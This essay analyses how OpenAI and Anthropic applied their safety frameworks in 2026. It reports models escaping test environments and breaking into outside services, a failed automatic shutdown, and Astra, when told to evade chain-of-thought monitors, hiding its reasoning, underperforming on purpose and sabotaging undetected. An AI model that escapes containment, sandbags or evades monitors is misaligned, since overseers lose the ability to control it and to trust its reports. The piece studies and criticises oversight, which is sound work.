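In July, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. On 20 September, an internal research model got limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to be offline.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, over by 18 August | July incident |
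| Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | July incident, probably prolonged by the finding about Astra |
| Work on Astra that fell short of the new security requirements | From 7 August, no published end date | Critical threshold |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Eleven days, until 1 October | September incident |

The cause of the two-week pause is the easiest to identify. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had paused this training to strengthen its systems after the Hugging Face incident. Fortune (2026) also attributed the pause to the incident, and attributed the further security restrictions to the evidence about Astra.

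The order of events supports this. At the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI engineer Michael Dalton said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff spoke there on 5 August, a day before the company reached its conclusion about Astra.

Forlini also reported that OpenAI told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This is hard to accept in full, because immediately after the incident OpenAI had stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI may have meant that it would have needed the safeguards eventually, which is probably true. It also had an incentive to present them as planned, since that looks better than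 reacting to a break-in.

The delay to the large training run is harder to attribute to a single cause. OpenAI held the run back after the July incident, but the run was meant for future versions of Astra, so the discovery that Astra might be Critical was another reason to wait. OpenAI cited both developments when it explained the slowdown but did not say how much each had contributed.

The threshold's clearest effect was on monitoring. After the July incident, OpenAI began requiring its new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which its strongest models used tools. On 7 August, because of the finding about Astra, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The restrictions on Astra workloads and on public access to its cyber functions also follow from the threshold, though Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview without one.

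Without the July incident, OpenAI would probably have done less. It would still have had to protect Astra during development, but it might have judged its existing test environments good enough, since nobody would have seen them fail. The incident gave the company's leaders a reason to take the written requirement seriously just as it took effect.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

By 18 August some of Astra's training and evaluation already met the new requirements and was going ahead, so OpenAI had not halted all development of the model. Whether this broke the rule depends on when OpenAI "specified" Critical safeguards. It published a list of security controls on 7 August but did not call them a Critical standard. It first set out the safeguards required for Critical abilities on 1 September, in the post that designated Astra as Critical.

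On a strict reading, all work on Astra should therefore have stopped until September. OpenAI could reply that its August finding was provisional, and that it had chosen suitable controls internally before describing them publicly. The framework's wording allows either reading, which is a fault in the rule. The formal designation did not stop any work, because OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days earlier.

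It is also unclear how long the threshold delayed the work. OpenAI did not say when the last Astra workload resumed. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, without saying whether the threshold or the July incident was the reason.

OpenAI mentioned neither its internal safety advisers nor the board committee that oversees release decisions in its four announcements between 7 August and 3 September. Outsiders can't tell whether the advisers recommended the release, asked for more time or disagreed among themselves, but the framework lets OpenAI's employees ask for a summary of the advisers' recommendation.

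The company did publish evidence about its safeguards:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In tests modelled on the July incident, Sol tried to get into systems outside its task 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off. Astra never did.
- In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

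OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, put Sol's rate in the second of these tests at 48%. OpenAI may have counted different versions of the test in the two posts, but Astra's result was zero in both.

These are large improvements, but they compare Astra with a model that had taken part in the July break-in. The framework requires OpenAI to set a target for how effective each safeguard must be, and none of the four announcements includes one. A refusal rate of 91.5% might be enough if other layers catch most of the remaining requests. Without a published target, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met its own standard or decided afterwards that the results were good enough.

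One result also weakened a safeguard OpenAI was relying on, monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the working it writes out before acting) to catch bad intentions early. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being noticed, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI had not seen it do this unprompted and still considered it better behaved than Sol. But good behaviour is harder to verify in a model that can hide its reasoning, so that assessment should not be taken to fully offset Astra's ability to evade the monitors.

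On 7 August OpenAI promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra's abilities, although its framework doesn't require such testing. People outside the company also tried to get past the safeguards before the launch. The release depended on whether the safeguards as a whole were sufficient, but the announcements don't include any outside body's judgement on that.

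OpenAI therefore kept the part of its promise that required extra protection during development. It acted within a day of reaching its conclusion, based on an internal test of an unreleased model, and never invoked the clause that lets it relax its safeguards when a rival is careless. It kept the part that required halting development only if that part is interpreted generously.

### Success, haste or publicity

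One argument that the framework worked is the speed of the first response. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*). Constantin thought the framework had taken effect but asked whether it had done so too late, since OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks.

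A stronger version of this complaint is that a model should not go from "possibly Critical" to general release in under four weeks. In that time OpenAI had to confirm the finding, rebuild parts of its research systems, train the model to refuse more requests and test the result. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the model is Critical but finds several of OpenAI's claims about its good behaviour unjustified. The reviewer thought some results that OpenAI presented as good news might be warning signs. A model that never misbehaves when a test tempts it to may have learned to recognise tests rather than to respect limits.

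The dates alone don't show whether four weeks was enough. OpenAI had been strengthening its defences against misuse since February, when it released the first model it treated as High for hacking, so it did not start from nothing in August. But its defences against a model acting on its own were much newer, and they failed in July and again on 20 September.

Others doubted the company's motives. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) called the designation "an admission and an advertisement at the same time", because buyers don't reject a product for being too powerful. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that not everyone takes the industry's warnings at face value. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reported that OpenAI was also facing a possible stock market listing. Investors might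 have welcomed Astra's capabilities but been much less pleased that the company had lost control of other models.

A desire for publicity explains the announcement better than it explains the slowdown. OpenAI could have advertised Astra's hacking skill without delaying a large training run, and the news of the pauses drew attention back to an embarrassing break-in.

There is little sign that OpenAI slowed down because it was short of computing power, although postponing a huge run does free chips for other uses. The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and OpenAI applied similar monitoring to the public version of Astra whenever it used tools. A company slowing down mainly to save chips would probably not have launched a model with monitoring that used so much computing power.

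### The September pause

The escape on 20 September tested the procedures that OpenAI had announced a month before. OpenAI had aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they were supposed to pause the work.

The system raised the alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

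This happened 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large training run on the grounds that the new safety requirements were in place. The framework requires protection during development as well as after release, and the protection during development did not work as OpenAI had described. The escaped model's access was limited, and the incident doesn't show that the safeguards on the public version of Astra failed.

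OpenAI responded with its broadest pause, suspending training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked its repairs and run more simulated attacks. It also abandoned the run that had produced the escaped model and planned a new one with further changes to the training. No capability threshold required these steps. OpenAI paused to find out why its systems had failed to prevent what the model did.

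OpenAI resumed this work on 1 October, under stricter terms than in August, but announced it only on 23 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that models in reinforcement learning now practise searching on a stored copy of web pages instead of the live internet, and that OpenAI must keep testing its defences before it authorises new training. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, says the ban on internet access will last until OpenAI considers its safeguards sufficient, which again leaves the decision to the company.

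The same summary quotes OpenAI's finding that nearly all the internal services it had left connected after July had flaws that gave its test agents a limited route to the internet. Some of those flaws were probably there when the large run restarted in August. If so, OpenAI's evidence that its research systems were safe enough was incomplete, and with a longer pause that summer, it might have found the flaws before a model did.

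On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* noted. Training had resumed three weeks earlier. It's a good sign that OpenAI let outsiders look for weaknesses and that they could publish what they found, but their findings came too late to influence the decision to resume.

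### Money and rivals

OpenAI wrote that the slowdown had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the July break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The delays probably cost more, but OpenAI has published no figure for them.

There is no public evidence that the pauses reduced OpenAI's revenue or put off investors. OpenAI had not announced a launch date for Astra, so outsiders can't say how many days of sales it lost because of the threshold. The company kept its products running throughout. On 29 September, during the broadest of the pauses, OpenAI (2026) added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. The company also kept producing new models. Soon after the launch, the LessWrong reviewer wrote that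 GPT-6.1 already existed.

Rivals don't seem to have changed their schedules because of Astra either. A lab that pauses for two weeks gives its competitors time to get ahead, a problem Anthropic had cited in February when it gave up its own promise to pause. OpenAI paused anyway. Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", and the company later proposed shared thresholds for all developers. Coordination also carries legal risk. In September Altman backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow development so that safeguards could catch up, and TechSpot reported that this had already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

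## Automated AI research, 2026: Anthropic declares a threshold met

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It based this finding on the models it expected to build next and on its overall rate of progress, and did not announce it separately. In August, OpenAI had held back some work because Astra might have reached a Critical threshold. Anthropic's policy did not require it to stop anything, and there is no public sign that it did so because of the finding.

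### Twice the pace of progress

The threshold is meant to detect recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which a model helps researchers build a better one, which then helps them build the next even faster. In such a loop, dangerous abilities of every kind could improve faster than anyone can test for them.

Anthropic counts the threshold as met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that it observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. In the second case, automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

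In Anthropic's example of a doubling, a company's training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each triple in an ordinary year, which together have the same effect as 9 times the compute. Two such years bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times, so the company has doubled its pace if it gains 81-fold in a single year.

Doubling the researchers' output would achieve far less. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' work and computing for experiments matter equally to better algorithms. Algorithmic progress then speeds up only with the square root of the researchers' output, so twice the output makes it about 1.4 times as fast. Putting that assumption together with Anthropic's numbers gives:

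| In one year | Algorithms | Compute | Total gain | Years of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Researchers' output doubles | 4.7× | 3× | 14× | 1.2 |
| Threshold | 27× | 3× | 81× | 2 |

If compute keeps growing as before, meeting the threshold requires algorithms to improve three times as fast and researchers to get nine times as much done. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, puts the requirement at roughly four to nine times at first. She thinks it may be about ten by now, because researchers make the easiest improvements first.

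Faster programming can also lead people to overestimate how much research has sped up. One reader discussing a post by Kwa, another METR researcher, gave the example of a researcher who spends half their time on work other than coding. If that work can't speed up and every project needs it, even instant coding would at most double the researcher's output.

The evidence comes late because a company can measure progress only by testing models it has already trained. A high score in November reflects research done months earlier, and it takes several models to tell a new trend from one unusually good release. By then, research has been moving faster for some time, perhaps with the help of models the public has never seen. That is a good reason for the policy to include the words "or expect", but they also let Anthropic base a finding on forecasts that outsiders can't check.

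### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic first assessed this danger in its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests.

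The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and covered the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of 2. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic was less confident than before that it had not met the threshold. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explained that the company's best tests had become too easy for its models, so they could no longer measure how fast the models were improving.

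METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a sentence from it that the public didn't see: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, though Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely too high than too low. So "less than 2" was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

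METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

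Anthropic had used a stricter standard for biological weapons, adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had met the threshold. Under that standard, Anthropic would have had to treat the research threshold as met in August 2026, since it privately thought that plausible. The newer policy applies only once Anthropic "determines" that it has met the threshold, so the company can wait until it is more certain.

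Anthropic had also revised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date the August report covered. It was the second revision since February, and Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The revised threshold isn't met if AI is only keeping progress from slowing down, which is a sound change because a steady pace isn't a runaway loop. If Anthropic made the revision to avoid the threshold, as the convenient timing might suggest, it gained only four months.

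### METR's measurement

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's data, including test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. METR did not use the unreleased models itself. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

The "about twice" figure is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main calculation used a combined score from many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's progress had also been relatively slow for a period before late 2025, which could make the later speedup look bigger than it was. News coverage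 conveyed little of this uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened by reporting that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

The cause is harder to establish than the speed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them work about 12 times faster. That is close to the speedup Cotra thinks a doubling requires, but METR gave the polls very little weight, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

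In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, in order to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. There is a serious reason for the redactions, since revealing how to speed up research would spread the danger that the threshold addresses. But they also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which concern motivated any particular redaction. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the study and endorsed a call for Congress to subpoena the redacted material.

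Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so the public evidence can't settle whether she is right. The range also shows that no one can measure this quantity nearly as precisely as a threshold of exactly 2 requires.

### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic changed its position while preparing to sell shares. Zinner compared the successive versions of its prospectus, the document in which a company tells investors about its business and risks.

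| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | First prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
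| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

The last two entries are compatible. The system card assessed one model, which Anthropic also thought was not close to replacing its research staff. The amendment based its finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic did not name those models or give the speedup it expected from them. METR had seen some of the forecasts but could not describe them.

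METR's work may have influenced the change. Its access ended four days before the first amendment, and it published five days before the second. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so Anthropic could equally have reached the same view independently. No published document gives METR's findings as the reason for the change.

### What the finding set in motion

Anthropic's policy lists the measures the company plans to take at this threshold. Several were in place or under way before Anthropic declared the threshold met.

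| Measure | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ambitious research projects on security | Launched by April, but the policy also calls for completing them |
| "Eyes on everything": full records of AI development, which AI searches for threats | Still a plan in Zinner's account of 12 November |
| Systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour | The August risk report already drew on an alignment assessment |
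| Internal testing that finds more jailbreaks than outside bounty hunters do | Completed on 6 October |
| Risk reports with outside review | METR had reviewed the August section on research; the next report is due by mid-February 2027 |

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company finished the testing goal almost three months before its target date of 1 January 2027. It had built an automated system and compared it with bounty programmes for its biological-weapons safeguards. That is useful preparation, but it covers only one way a faster lab could become more dangerous. Existing safeguards can also fail unnoticed. In August Anthropic disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that had lasted eleven months.

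According to GovAI, the policy commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap once it meets this threshold. Anthropic had set those goals in February and was already pursuing them. After declaring the threshold met, it wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports. Anthropic deserves credit for preparing early, but it doesn't seem to have started any measure because it met the threshold.

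Under Anthropic's old policy, the same finding might have been very expensive, since it could have triggered both the requirement for security against state-backed thieves and the promise to pause. The February rewrite made more difference for this threshold than for any other Anthropic has reached. The old rule might not have applied yet, though, because it covered only existing models and the finding may have concerned models the company expected.

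The same gap weakens Anthropic's current duty to get outside review of heavily redacted risk reports. That duty applies only when a report covers a model that crosses this threshold. Anthropic has declared the threshold met without naming any such model, so it could argue that the duty hasn't begun. Its promise to delay a model when Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else does cover a model that it "will imminently develop". But Anthropic is unlikely to conclude that it has such a lead, because OpenAI is so close behind.

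### A safety finding in a securities filing

Anthropic went ahead with its share sale on 19 November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each for about $81 billion. The Associated Press reported it as the largest initial public offering on record. That morning, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

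Anthropic had legal reasons to put the finding in the prospectus. A company that sells shares in the United States can be sued for hiding a material risk from buyers, and Anthropic's own policy treated the threshold as a sign of catastrophic risk. Its first prospectus gave about 90 of roughly 300 pages to possible dangers, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The wording changed gradually, apparently because lawyers were keeping the document accurate as the facts changed. Zinner found no announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where a company would normally publish news it wanted the public to discuss.

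But the disclosure also helped safety. Securities law probably made the finding public sooner than Anthropic's safety policy would have. The policy requires Anthropic to discuss its thresholds in each risk report, so the company might otherwise have said nothing official until February. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, but it had named no such model. A statement in a prospectus is also more credible than one in a blog post, because false claims in a prospectus carry legal penalties.

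The safety policy gave Anthropic a definite threshold to look for, and the law probably determined when and where the company told people. The law could not make Anthropic slow down, because a firm that warns its investors about a danger is free to carry on.

The news was not obviously bad for the share price either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the critic Mowshowitz (2026) interprets self-improving AI as Anthropic's core business plan, which the company told investors it needed to keep up with rivals. Some buyers may have taken the met threshold as evidence that the plan was working. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control through a special class of share, which would leave those buyers little power over safety decisions.

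### Calls to slow down

The strongest proposals for slowing automated research were made independently of the thresholds. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated research. In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had privately judged it plausible that progress had already doubled. This internal evidence may well have influenced him, although that summer's security incidents gave him other reasons.

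In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. This delay is aimed at the feedback loop and would give people time to study each model before it influenced its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

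Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the September call. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). His suspicion is reasonable because a company with billions of dollars can afford evaluators and delays more easily than a start-up can. But a rule confined to the most advanced labs would mainly burden the companies asking for it.

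OpenAI's leaders also favoured acting together. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Altman told staff in September the company could coordinate a voluntary slowdown with other labs, though he doubted all of them would agree. Jakub Pachocki, one of OpenAI's top scientists, urged voluntary pauses until the industry had shared safety benchmarks. OpenAI proposed common thresholds to replace each company's own definitions.

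On 24 November Axios reported, from more than two dozen sources, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models were safe to release. According to Parekh's summary of the debate in *AI* (2026), some wanted to keep such models inside the company and others wanted to stop training new ones. The Axios report relies on anonymous staff and doesn't show how common these views are.

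Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because outsiders might use it to hack. Keeping a model inside the company would do little to limit automated research, however, because a model speeds up research when the company's own staff use it. Anthropic told Axios that an internal model isn't safe just because it is internal. It also said that it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

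### Can one lab keep a costly rule?

Anthropic's main argument for replacing its old promises was that one company's pause does little good if careless rivals carry on. Automated research makes the argument stronger. A lab that pauses for three months while a competitor moves at double the old pace falls behind by what used to be six months' work. If the competitor is still accelerating, the gap keeps growing. The lab would have less influence over the most dangerous models and less ability to study them.

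Every leading lab can make this argument at once, pointing to the others as its reason for continuing. None of them then finds out whether the others would have followed if it had held back. The argument also covers only measures that would seriously slow a company down. A company does not lose a race by keeping better records, publishing more of METR's evidence or saying in advance what would make it stop. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic was willing to host evaluators without waiting for other labs, but wanted the rest of the pacing plan to apply across the industry.

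Anthropic could probably afford a short delay. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand even before the share sale. But it had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, and it needs fast-growing revenue to pay for that. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training more than once in 2026 and still released some of the strongest models. This is some evidence that a lab can survive a brief pause, but it doesn't show what a year-long pause would do.

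So the argument justifies Anthropic's refusal to promise an indefinite pause on its own, but not a threshold with almost no consequences. Anthropic could, for example, adopt Amodei's 60-day wait now and announce that it would drop the rule if no other lab had joined within a year. That would slow Anthropic down somewhat, but it would test whether other labs follow.

Shared thresholds would remove much of the excuse only if the labs measured the same thing. Google DeepMind has its own limits for AI that automates AI research and AI that accelerates it, and lists both as not reached for Gemini 4 Argon, according to FutureSearch. That could mean Google is behind Anthropic, its limits are higher, or it assesses single models while Anthropic took its expectations into account. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's,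 and recommends that third parties judge them all. METR has shown that an outside group can do some of this work, but it needed Anthropic's permission to begin and had to accept the company's redactions.
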